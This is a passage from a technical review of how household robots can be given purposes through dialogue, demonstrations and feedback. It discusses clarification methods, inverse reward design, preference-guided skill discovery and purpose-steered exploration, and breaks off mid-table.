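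In the last test, a robot running the complete system had to put a red cylinder in a box, and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials, it consistently reached the goal in three or four steps, close to the minimum. This is good evidence that a spoken purpose can focus a robot, but not that it can rule anything out, because none of the test purposes contained a prohibition and the researchers measured how fast the robot finished, not what else it learned.

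### What the similarity score leaves out

The rise in similarity shows that dialogue added the kind of detail found in the ideal descriptions. An owner wouldn't consider some of that detail part of the purpose. For example, the ideal text for the apples calls the red one "object2" and asks for an "x-position > 0.5", terms that come from the robot's software. The low starting scores may therefore reflect missing technical vocabulary as well as vague intentions.

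A high similarity score doesn't show that the details are right. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine models rated the negation as more similar than the paraphrase, and the ninth rated them equal. The same problem can occur with longer texts. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed by two words that didn't change the meaning scored 0.96, and negating one of the sentences raised the score to 0.98.

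Neither work tested the model that Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues used, so the size of the effect in that model is unknown. But a paragraph that swapped the two apples would use nearly the same words as the ideal one and could well get an excellent score.

Comparing a purpose with the ideal text also can't reveal what the ideal text omits. If the dialogue had led an owner to add "and leave the bag on the table alone", the purpose would have improved, but its similarity to the ideal text would probably have fallen. The expert's judgement of the drives and the robot's behaviour are both better evidence than the similarity score.

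### An apple past the edge of the table

The drive for the red apple, $\max(0,\ 0.5-x)$, shows how an omission remains after the translation. The drive is 0.3 when the apple is on the left at $x = 0.2$, falls to 0.1 when it is moved to 0.4, and is zero at 0.6. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues write that the formula ensures the apple is placed on the right side of the table.

They don't discuss positions further to the right, but the formula covers them. If the table ends at $x = 1$ and the apple rolls off and stops at 1.2, then $0.5 - 1.2 = -0.7$, and the drive is $\max(0, -0.7) = 0$. As long as the robot can still locate the apple, an apple on the floor satisfies the mission as fully as one on the table. A crushed apple at 0.8 also satisfies it, as does an apple that the robot has dropped into a guest's open bag at 0.8, because the formula has no term for height, damage or containers. The other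 three drives don't rule these states out. Two of them concern the green apple, and the third is above zero whenever the robot has let go of the red one, wherever it ends up.

The two grasping missions also cause a problem once both apples are in place, because the empty hand leaves both grasping drives above zero. A robot that only minimized the weighted sum of its drives would then have a reason to pick up the green apple again and keep holding it.

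A designer could add $\max(0,\ x-1)$ to the red apple's drive, so that the drive rises again once the apple passes the edge. This would handle the floor but not the bag, and somebody would have to think of each such case. The owner is unlikely to catch the problem, because they approve the paragraph before the system writes the formulas. It might help if the system searched for strange states in which a drive is zero and asked the owner about them. Most people could say at once whether an apple on the floor is acceptable, even if they couldn't have found the gap by reading the formula.

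### Noticing that a request is unclear

A robot needs some sign that a request is unclear before it can ask a useful question. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues noticed that when they translated a well-specified purpose into drives several times, they got essentially the same drives each time, while an ambiguous purpose often produced different ones. They suggest using this variation to trigger more dialogue.

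Park, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *CLARA*, had already built a detector on a similar idea. Their method gives a language model the same command 15 times, each time with different worked examples and with the objects in the scene listed in a different order. If the command is clear, these changes shouldn't matter much. The method measures disagreement as the average distance between the answers:

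$$\sigma = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lVert g(y_i) - g(y_j) \rVert$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers and $g$ turns the key word of answer $y_i$ into a vector. In one example, the command is "pick a block" and the model's three answers are the yellow, red and blue blocks. The distances between these answers are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, which average about 2.2. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the model checks whether the robot could do the task. If it could, the robot asks the person for more information.

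The threshold is the level that 80% of clear commands stay below, so the method will question roughly one clear command in five. It sorted 5,222 commands into clear, ambiguous and impossible ones with 71% accuracy. Its most instructive failure came with the command "Cook something delicious for me". The robot chose bacon and bread. Nothing in the request supported that choice, but the model's answer was stable, so the disagreement stayed below the threshold at every step.

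*AM-Bench* (2026), a test of software agents, distinguishes ambiguity, in which a request has several reasonable readings, from missingness, in which it omits a key requirement. "Bring me the cup" is ambiguous if there are two cups. "Tidy the toys" omits the guest's handbag, and a language model might well produce the same plan for it 15 times in a row. Disagreement among repeated plans is therefore a sensible signal of ambiguity but a weak signal of missingness. This weakness matters because so much unintended knowledge comes from things that nobody mentioned.

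### Doubt with a guarantee

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) chose their threshold to guarantee a success rate. In their method, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model assigns each option $y$ a confidence $\hat f(y)$, which may be badly wrong.

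To correct for this, the researchers collect example situations with known right answers and record $1 - \hat f$ for the right answer in each. They then choose a cut-off $\hat q$ that is large enough to cover slightly more than a share $1-\epsilon$ of the examples, where $\epsilon$ is the failure rate the user will accept. In a new situation, the robot keeps the options

$$C = \{\, y : \hat f(y) \geq 1 - \hat q \,\}$$

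and acts if only one remains. Otherwise it asks. With a cut-off of 0.7, for instance, it keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl has 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, the robot asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl has 0.9, it goes ahead.

The right answer is in $C$ with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, however inaccurate the model's confidence is. A worse model leaves more options in $C$, so the robot asks for help more often. In one experiment, a physical robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. The target was 75% success, and the arm achieved 74% over 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked, but it needed help in 92% of the trials. Across the experiments, KnowNo required 10–24% less help than other methods.

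The guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly, the robot can carry out the chosen step, and the text given to the model describes the relevant objects. New situations must also come from the same distribution as the examples. An open-ended learning robot has great trouble meeting this last condition, because designers build it to keep finding new situations. The guarantee covers only whether the robot completes the task, so a robot that looks through three private drawers before bringing the right cup counts as a success.

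Methods for deciding when a robot should ask for clarification can also fail on harder requests. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with an ambiguous version and a clear one. A good robot should ask which mug the owner wants, but not whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. On these tasks, KnowNo and two related methods typically either never asked or always asked. When Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo on its original, simpler tasks, it performed about as well as it had originally, so the poor results seem to come from the harder tasks. They suspect overconfidence, because the models often scored one option far above the rest.

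Those were older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, but later work found similar problems. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) reports that larger models, better prompts and further training brought only superficial improvements in recognising unclear questions about a robot's surroundings. *CLARA* (2026), which describes a different system with the same name, found that without specific guidance, models that process images and text overestimate how well they understand vague commands. The best recent figures come from software agents. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague and clear. A high rate of questions is not in itself a good sign, because agents that asked at similar rates could differ substantially in judgement.

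### Inferring a goal from speech and action

People also show what they want by starting to do it. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents BALI, a system for a robot that cooks with a person. BALI has no fixed list of dishes. If someone asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and fetches oats and fruit, a language model proposes goals such as fruit oatmeal or a parfait and scores how well each fits. The system revises these goals after every action.

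BALI asks a question when its uncertainty outweighs the cost of interrupting:

$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g) \;>\; C(t)\,\log n$$

The left side is the entropy of the probabilities $p(g)$ over the $n$ candidate goals, which is highest when all are equally likely. The cost $C(t)$ jumps after each question and then falls steadily to a minimum. With four candidate dishes at probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.68 times $\log 4$, so the robot would keep quiet while the cost was 0.8 and ask once it had fallen to 0.5. It picks the question whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most, such as "Warm or chilled?" to tell oatmeal from a parfait.

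In 967 simulated sessions, BALI without questions caused 4.90 unnecessary steps per meal, compared with 11 to 14 for systems that relied on speech or actions alone. With questions, this fell to 4.10, or 3.12 with a larger language model. BALI asked an average of 1.94 questions per meal. Most of the benefit came from combining speech with action, and the questions added a smaller but worthwhile gain. The simulated cooks never made a mistake or changed their minds. The only real-world tests were three trials with members of the research group.

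Cooking is a fairly easy case because the person's actions are all steps towards one dish. It is less clear which actions would reveal a purpose such as "learn to be useful in this house". Watching the family for such evidence would raise the same privacy problem as watching them to learn their rules.

### What questions cost the owner

The wording of a question affects whether people can answer it. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) had a system ask about the visible feature that best distinguishes the objects in view. When several features were equally good, it chose the one people remember most easily, based on a survey of 1,200 people. Printed text and colour were generally easy to remember, while size and material were hard.

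With these questions, the robot identified the right object from a single answer in 88.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% when a model worded the question freely and 73.7% when the model had to choose one feature by itself. The tests assumed that the robot had detected every object correctly, and every scene had a question whose answer would identify the right object. Even so, more than one exchange in ten failed, which makes KnowNo's assumption of correct answers look optimistic.

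In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured the burden more directly. Eighteen people wearing smart glasses tidied objects in a mock home while teaching a robot who owned each object and how they used it. In one round they decided for themselves what to teach. In the others the robot asked up to three questions per object, either during the tidying or afterwards. Participants rated the burden of each round from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

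| | Participant decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

The robot's questions clearly spared people from working out what it didn't know. The differences in interruption were only suggestive, and overall workload hardly changed. Eleven of the 18 participants ranked questions during the task first. The participants were mostly students and the session lasted about an hour, so the study can't show how people would feel after a month of questions.

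A robot's questions seem more worthwhile when its owner is giving it a purpose than when the owner is giving it a single command. Three rounds of dialogue are a lot of trouble for one cup of coffee, but not much trouble if the answers will guide weeks of learning. An owner who wants to limit unintended knowledge should therefore probably accept a fairly long conversation at the start, especially if it covers things the robot should leave alone.

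The answers contain information about the household. Hu and colleagues' system stores who owns an object, what they use it for and under what conditions, and the glasses send first-person video to a server. The person who answers has at least chosen to tell the robot something, but the video can also record guests who never agreed to share anything.

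## Teaching a purpose by demonstration and feedback

An owner who forgot to mention the handbag will probably still leave it alone when tidying, and would object if a robot opened it. What the owner does and objects to can therefore teach a robot things the instructions left out. A robot can learn this way from demonstrations, examples of good results, people's choices between two results, and corrections to something it has just done.

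*A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* describes two ways to build a mission from examples. The robot can study several results that satisfy the person and infer the purpose behind them, or it can discover goals by itself and ask the person to approve them. Either way, it has to generalise from a few cases, and a few cases, such as three photographs of a tidy room, can fit many purposes. Each further case takes the person some effort.

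### From choices to purposes

The usual starting point is Bayes' rule. Let $R$ be a candidate purpose, written as a reward, and $c$ the choice a person made:

$$P(R \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(c \mid R')\,P(R')}, \qquad P(c \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

$P(R)$ is how plausible the robot considered the purpose beforehand. The formula on the right is the softmax rule again. Here it represents the assumption that people pick better options more often, but not always. The higher $\beta$ is, the more reliably they pick the best one.

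Suppose a robot watches its owner tidy up. One toy is lying in a guest's open bag, and the owner leaves it there. The robot assigns probability 1/2 to each of two purposes, and $\beta$ is 1. Leaving the toy is worth 0 under both.

| Candidate purpose | Value of taking the toy | Chance that the owner leaves it | Probability after seeing this once | After seeing it twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every toy goes in the box | 1 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
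| Every toy except those in bags | −2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

In a room without bags, both purposes predict the same behaviour, so a hundred demonstrations there would leave both probabilities at 0.5. The robot also can't infer a purpose that isn't on its list, because that purpose starts with a probability of zero and no evidence can raise it.

The same rule covers comparisons and corrections. If a person watches two recordings and prefers one, $c$ is the preferred recording and $R(c)$ is its total reward. An owner who takes the toy out of the gripper and puts it back in the bag has also chosen one result over another.

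### Treating a written reward as evidence

Writing a reward is a choice too, so a robot can reason about it in the same way. This is the idea behind inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised as

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\tilde r, \tilde M)\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward the designer wrote, $r^*$ is the one they intended, and $\tilde M$ is the environment they had in mind. The behaviour $\xi$ is what a robot following $\tilde r$ would do there. A designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in $\tilde M$ scores well under $r^*$. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate $r^*$. If two candidates differ only in how they value things that $\tilde M$ doesn't contain, the written reward is no evidence for one over the other.

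Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for reaching a target while keeping off the grass, with only grass and dirt in mind, but 5% of the test map was lava. The robot drew several candidate rewards from its probabilities and chose the route that did best under the worst of them:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_{r \in \text{samples}} r(\xi)$$

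The robot entered the lava far less often than one that took the written reward literally. The task was harder when the robot first had to classify each square as one of the terrains the designer knew about, because it could mistake lava for the target.

Suppose a designer wrote "one point per toy" while picturing a playroom without bags, and the robot finds a handbag with two toys in it. Its candidate rewards subtract 0, 5 or 20 points for searching a bag. The reward as written makes the search worth 2 points. But the robot plans for the worst case, $2 - 20 = -18$, so it leaves the bag alone even though nobody mentioned bags. Few other methods deal so directly with what a designer leaves out.

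Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would stay away from an unexpected pot of gold. This is a bigger problem for an open-ended learning robot, because it gets a curiosity reward for approaching the same things that worst-case planning makes it avoid. In a new house, it might leave nearly everything alone. The robot must also be given the situations the designer had in mind, and the true reward must be close to one of the candidate rewards.

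*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, a 2018 follow-up, reduces the doubt by having the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments. The method treats each reward as another observation and combines them. A designer could write one reward for the playroom and another for a hallway full of bags, which is probably easier than writing one that suits both.

### Why an unsure robot has reason to ask

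Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to handling such doubts. The theory of assistance games explains why a robot would ask them. In an assistance game, a person and a robot share one reward function, but the robot starts out unsure what it is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that this setup removes the robot's incentive to deceive, since its performance depends on what the person wants rather than on the feedback they give.

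After one demonstration, the robot in the table assigns a probability of 0.23 to the purpose that includes toys in bags. Taking the toy is worth $0.23 \times 1 + 0.77 \times (-2) \approx -1.3$ on average, and leaving it is worth 0. If the robot asks first and takes the toy only with permission, it can expect 0.23 minus the penalty for interrupting, so it should ask if that penalty is less than 0.23. After the second demonstration, asking is worth only 0.09 before the penalty. A robot that was certain of the purpose would expect to gain nothing by asking, even if it was wrong.

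This assumes that the owner answers correctly and that the robot has thought of the question. The robot also needs a model of how people respond to its actions. *AssistanceZero* tests the approach in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a structure without knowing in advance what it is. An algorithm that separates predicting from acting produced much more effective assistants than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This is encouraging for inferring what someone is building, but a household purpose is harder to infer. Much of it concerns things the person would rather the robot didn't do or learn, and the robot can't observe those preferences in anything the person builds.

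### Telling aims from mistakes

The owner may have left the toy in the bag because they didn't see it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how serious this ambiguity can be. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. The planner turns the reward into behaviour $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

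| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
|---|---|
| Bags left alone | Picks the best option |
| Every toy in the box | Tries to, but overlooks toys in bags |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine |
| Bags searched | Always picks the worst option |

All four rows predict that the toy stays in the bag. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof holds even for a robot that knows what the person would do in every situation.

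Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, fails here too because it would tend to favour the absurd ones. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. The "fixed routine" explanation is about as short as an explanation can be, while a realistic account of human biases would be long.

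People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest addressing the problem by building a small set of them into the robot. The formula with $\beta$ already contains one, that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This assumption can mislead the robot when people make the same mistake repeatedly.

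One reply is to measure a person's mistakes on tasks where their aim is known. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores this approach. Suppose the owner, when asked to collect every toy in the house, overlooks toys in bags 60% of the time. If the owner overlooks them equally often during ordinary tidying, the chance of leaving the toy rises to $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.27 \approx 0.71$ under the first purpose in the earlier table and to 0.95 under the second. The probability that bags are off limits is then 0.57 after one demonstration, instead of 0.77.

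Known biases can even help the robot learn what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards of different sizes lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the robot can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which shows the robot their preference.

Each reply assumes either that the robot knows the person's biases or that those biases carry over from one task to another, so both work around Armstrong and Mindermann's result without refuting it. This seems good enough for tidying toys, since nobody seriously suspects that an owner wants the opposite of everything they do. But ordinary mistakes remain a problem. If an owner absent-mindedly takes a toy from a guest's bag, the robot gets evidence that taking toys from bags is acceptable.

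### Guiding where the robot explores

Even a robot that has inferred its purpose correctly has to decide what to practise. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, let people influence that decision directly. Their method, HuGE, shows a person two states the robot has reached and asks which is closer to the goal $g$. From the answers it learns an estimated distance $f(s,g)$, and it then picks a state to explore from with probability

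$$P(s) \propto e^{-\alpha f(s,g)}$$

The robot returns to that state and acts at random from there. It learns its skills separately, by treating every state it reached as if it had been the goal, so the actions that led there become an example of how to reach it. If people give wrong answers, the robot explores less efficiently, but the errors don't carry over into its skills.

In one study, 109 people in 13 countries supplied 2,678 comparisons for a simulated kitchen. The researchers suggested that each person make 30, which took less than two minutes on average. A physical robot was also trained with comparisons, after five demonstrations of each task. It learned to pick up and place an object with about 130 comparisons over 20 hours, and to draw with 150 over 6 hours.

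HuGE focuses exploration with impressively little human feedback. But it would be a poor way to keep a robot from learning particular things, because the robot learns from every state it visits, whatever people think of that state. If it opened a handbag by chance, it would use the episode to learn how to open one again. Torne and colleagues measured how often the robot reached its target goals, but not what else it had learned to do.

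### Feedback on the skills themselves

Skill discovery is a form of self-directed learning in which a robot acquires a varied set of behaviours without any task. In a common version, each skill has a code $z$, and the robot places each state $s$ at a point $\phi(s)$ on a learned map. It earns

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Since each code rewards movement in a different direction on the map, the robot learns to do many different things. They can include rolling along the ground and wandering into hazards.

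Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, used eight short videos, four of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted, to guide what a simulated four-legged robot learned. Their system, DoDont, trains a classifier on the videos and multiplies the robot's reward by the classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely a movement is to be a wanted one. The robot mostly learned to roll when trained without the videos, but learned to run upright when trained with them. It ran in all directions, although the videos showed only a few. In another test, where half the terrain was hazardous, robots explored the safe half and largely avoided the other.

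A hand-written reward did better still in the hazard test, where the rule was easy to write. It did worse than the videos at teaching a simulated cheetah to run without flipping, because ordinary running sometimes triggered the penalty for flips. Videos therefore seem most useful for things people recognise easily but struggle to define. The unwanted examples mattered too, since a version that only encouraged good behaviour learned much more slowly. Kim and colleagues took their videos from the same simulated environments in which the robots learned, and they acknowledge that such footage is hard to get in the real world. To teach a robot not to search handbags, for example, somebody would have to film a similar robot searching one.

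Multiplying a positive reward by a number between 0 and 1 can reduce it to zero for an unwanted movement, but can't turn it into a penalty. A robot could still go through the bag on its way to a larger reward.

Adding a reward learned from people's preferences avoids this. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) had a program stand in for a person and compare pairs of recordings. They added the resulting reward, which can be negative, to the reward for varied skills. A simulated robot learned to move around a room with four hazardous areas. A second controller, given no information about the hazards, then used the robot's skills to reach new goals.

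| Source of the skills | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| Skill discovery without feedback | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| With preferences (HaSD) | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| A method that puts preferences first and variety second | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD reduced the hazard cost by 44% and hardly affected success. The safer method reached far fewer goals, and even its hazard cost was well above zero. The standard settings for this room called for 1,280 comparisons, and with only 40, the skills were about as badly aligned as with none. In a separate test, the researchers themselves made 1,400 comparisons in an hour. A reward model trained on these gave results similar to those from simulated feedback, though noisier.

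### Cheaper feedback in 2026

In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) replaced comparisons with labels. A person watches a short recording and names the behaviour, such as "running", or marks it as irrelevant. With only 40 labels, their method, SRSD, still outperformed a method without feedback. Free exploration may have little to do with what people want. When the researchers picked recordings at random, only 15% from a four-legged robot and 2% from a hopping one showed a relevant behaviour. In a test with real feedback, the researchers gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes and disagreed with the simulated labels 30% of the time. That disagreement is a good reason to treat the other results with some caution, since nearly all of them rely on simulated people.

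Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, ask people to mark short recordings as good, neutral or bad. Their method spreads these labels to similar states. If $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances on the learned map from a state to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples, the reward there is multiplied by

$$w = \frac{e^{-d_1} + 2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}$$

A state at distances of 0.5, 2 and 3 gets a weight of about 0.3, which discourages the robot from exploring there. Luan and colleagues report that, given few labels, robots avoided hazards and performed nearly as well as robots with ideal guidance.

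A state equally far from all three kinds of example gets a weight of 1, the same as a neutral state. COLLIE may therefore treat a state as acceptable when it is unlike anything a person has judged, whereas inverse reward design would treat it as possibly terrible. To reduce this risk, COLLIE has people label the recordings least like those they have already labelled. It also assumes that consecutive states are about equally desirable, which is reasonable for walking towards a pit but less so for opening a bag, where a single movement separates an acceptable state from an unacceptable one.

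Other researchers try to reduce the work required of any one person. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang (2025) uses a large pretrained model instead of a person to score states, which stopped a simulated cheetah from flipping and rolling. The method in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) learns skills from many people's preferences and is designed to preserve the criteria those people share. Such methods probably work better for common rules, such as "do not break things", than for a rule that only one household has.

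### What the person never sees

People can judge only what they see, and usually only after the robot has done it. HaSD and SRSD both begin with a period of exploration without feedback, so that people have something worth judging. During that period, a home robot could look inside a handbag, and labelling the search as bad afterwards would only make another one less likely.

People also see only a small sample of the robot's behaviour. In HuGE's pick-and-place experiment, people made 130 comparisons in 20 hours, or about one every nine minutes, and each covered just two moments. SRSD shows people more of the behaviours it predicts are relevant, which uses their time well for teaching wanted skills but gives them fewer chances to notice unwanted ones.

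The format of the feedback can hide still more. When the researchers tested HaSD and SRSD with real feedback, they looked at still images of the robot's path across the floor. The path shows if the robot crossed a hazardous area, but if the robot stops beside a handbag, the path doesn't show whether its camera looked inside. Camera images would show that, but they would also show people what was in the bag. Sending pictures of a simulated kitchen to 109 people in 13 countries did no harm, but pictures of a real kitchen might have shown them somebody's letters.

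## Using a purpose to direct exploration

People usually give feedback after a robot has explored something. A robot with a purpose can use that purpose earlier, to decide what to explore. According to CORDIS, the PILLAR-Robots project planned to bias its robots' perception, motivation and decisions towards their purposes. If an owner wants help with fruit, for example, the designer could start each practice session with the robot's hand beside the fruit bowl, make the robot attend mainly to fruit, have it set itself goals that involve fruit, or give it an extra reward for handling fruit.

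Each of these methods makes the robot more likely to learn about fruit, but none ensures that it won't learn about the letters in the drawer. A robot that starts at the bowl can still reach the drawer, and a bonus for fruit doesn't make the letters easier to predict. Narrowing the robot's attention comes closest, because a robot can't record what its camera images leave out, but it might then knock over a glass it can't see.

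### Two explorers without a purpose

Experiments on steering by purpose need an unsteered robot for comparison, such as LEXA. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) describes LEXA's two policies, an explorer and an achiever. The explorer plans inside the world model to find states where several predictors disagree, and the robot carries out the plan and stores the images. The achiever then practises recreating the scenes in stored images chosen at random. Afterwards, a person can show the robot a picture of the result they want.

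*ALAN* (Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak, 2023), a successor, made this kind of exploration fast enough for a real arm. It removed the robot's own body from the camera images and rewarded visible change in the rest of the image, along with uncertainty about that change. It also used an object detector to start the hand near an object, so the arm spent less time moving through empty space. In two toy kitchens, the arm explored with fewer than 150 short sequences of movements. When people then showed it pictures of goals, it could pick up a knife and open a cabinet or a fridge.

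In a home, an object detector could find both a handbag and a fruit bowl, and emptying the bag would change the scene more than lifting an apple. Starting near detected objects doesn't keep the robot away from other things either. Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak point out that the robot can later start from random points and train on objects the detector missed.

### Starting near the right object

The robot that Cartoni and colleagues built in 2025 adds a purpose to LEXA. They call the method Purpose-Directed Open-Ended Learning, or POEL, and it rests on the idea that different classes of task involve different classes of object. The owner speaks the purpose aloud and software turns it into text. An object detector lists what is on the table, and a language model picks the objects on the list that matter for the purpose. The arm then starts near one of them and explores for the reward

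$$r = r_{\text{disagreement}} + \mathbf{1}[d < 15\text{ cm}] + \mathbf{1}[h \geq 5\text{ cm}]$$

where $d$ is the distance from the hand to the relevant object and $h$ is how far the object has risen from its initial position. Each indicator is 1 or 0, and all three parts have equal weight. The robot also learns to predict the two bonuses, so it can count them when it tries out movements in its world model.

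The invented numbers below show what this reward encourages when the owner has asked the robot to learn about blue objects and a bag is within reach.

| Activity | Disagreement | Near the blue cube | Cube lifted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look in the bag with an empty hand, away from the cube | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hold the blue cube still | 0.0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Carry the blue cube to a box | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
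| Look in the bag while holding the blue cube | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |

The bonuses lead the robot to pick up the cube. After that they stay constant, so curiosity determines what the robot does with it. This is probably why the arms in the experiment learned to push the cube and put it in a box, although neither action earned a bonus. It is also why the last row has the highest total. The purpose encourages the robot to pick up the cube but doesn't discourage it from disturbing the bag.

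Cartoni and colleagues tested a simulated arm in the middle of a table with three cubes and two boxes. The arm received colour images of only 64 by 64 pixels, and a picture set each of its 24 goals: 6 arm postures, 2 reaching goals, 8 pushing goals and 8 pick-and-place goals. They compared POEL with LEXA and with their own version of ALAN, because ALAN's code was not available. POEL made gains with the cube named in its purpose, including in picking it up and placing it in the correct box, which the other two methods had not begun to learn. On the postures, all the methods did about equally well, with the ALAN version slightly behind.

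These results come from three training runs per condition, or nine for LEXA, which is enough to show a large effect but not to measure it precisely. The pushing test was lenient, since the cube only had to end up within 15 cm of its target. POEL had both a better starting position and two extra rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which of them improved the results. The language model's task was also easy, because it is obvious which objects are blue. A purpose like "tidy the house" would make nearly every object relevant, so the method could do little to direct exploration.

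POEL lost only some of its performance with the green cube, which was outside its purpose, so the purpose reduced learning about that cube without preventing it. The reward never penalized touching the green cube, so the loss probably came from the arm spending more of its time on the blue one. The experiment could hardly have shown that a purpose prevents a robot from learning to pick and place, because the unsteered robots didn't learn that skill with any cube.

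Steering exploration toward particular objects could even make matters worse in a home. If the purpose is to learn about toys and the detector finds one in a guest's open handbag, POEL may start the arm beside the bag.

### Goals that resemble earlier successes

A purpose can also influence which goals the robot sets itself. *Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning* (Morelli, Romero and colleagues, 2025) adds a bias towards certain goals to H-GRAIL, the architecture that practises goals according to its growing competence. The robot favours goals that share features with states for which the user has already rewarded it, and explores them even if they have not yet earned a reward themselves. The user doesn't have to name any objects, but the robot must succeed at least once before it can make this comparison.

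A simple way to write such a bias is

$$v'_g = v_g + \lambda\,\text{sim}(g, G^+)$$

where $v_g$ is the robot's recent growth in competence at goal $g$, $G^+$ is the set of rewarded goals, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the steering. Suppose the owner has rewarded the robot for putting an apple in the basket. The table uses invented values and a softmax choice with a temperature of 0.1.

| Goal | Growth in competence | Similarity to the rewarded goal | Chance at $\lambda=0$ | Chance at $\lambda=0.5$ | Chance at $\lambda=1$ |
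|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pear in the basket | 0.10 | 0.8 | 19% | 59% | 82% |
| Drawer open | 0.20 | 0.1 | 51% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Apple in the handbag | 0.15 | 0.6 | 31% | 36% | 18% |

Steering almost entirely stops the robot from pursuing the drawer goal, which has little to do with fruit. But moderate steering makes the robot slightly more likely to put an apple in the handbag, because that goal closely resembles the one the owner rewarded. The more an unwanted goal resembles a wanted one, the less a bias towards similar goals helps to prevent it, and an owner may be least likely to think of the unwanted goals with the closest resemblance.

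Morelli and colleagues tested their method in several domains in a two-dimensional grid world and several on a real robot. It collected more of the rewards users cared about than a version driven by intrinsic motivation alone, especially when there were many distracting goals. The advantage probably grows with the share of distractors because there is more wasted practice to redirect. If nine goals in ten are distractors, a robot that practises all goals equally spends a tenth of its time on useful ones, so directing all its practice to those could multiply that time by ten, compared with at most doubling it if only half the goals are distractors.

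They also report that the robot could still discover and learn about its environment by itself. This helps an owner who wants the robot to keep finding things nobody thought to ask for, but it also means the robot could still learn the distractors.

### Asking a model what is interesting

Many owners will have no definite purpose, or one that covers only part of what they want. Researchers have therefore used language models, which are trained on large amounts of human writing, to estimate what people would find worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) combines these estimates with learning progress. A language model labels each task as interesting or boring given what the agent can already do, and *OMNI* multiplies the chance of practising a boring task by 0.001.

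One of their tests used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks such as collecting wood. The researchers added 90 boring tasks, such as collecting two, three or more pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives medians over ten runs.

| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned | Success rate on interesting tasks |
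|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
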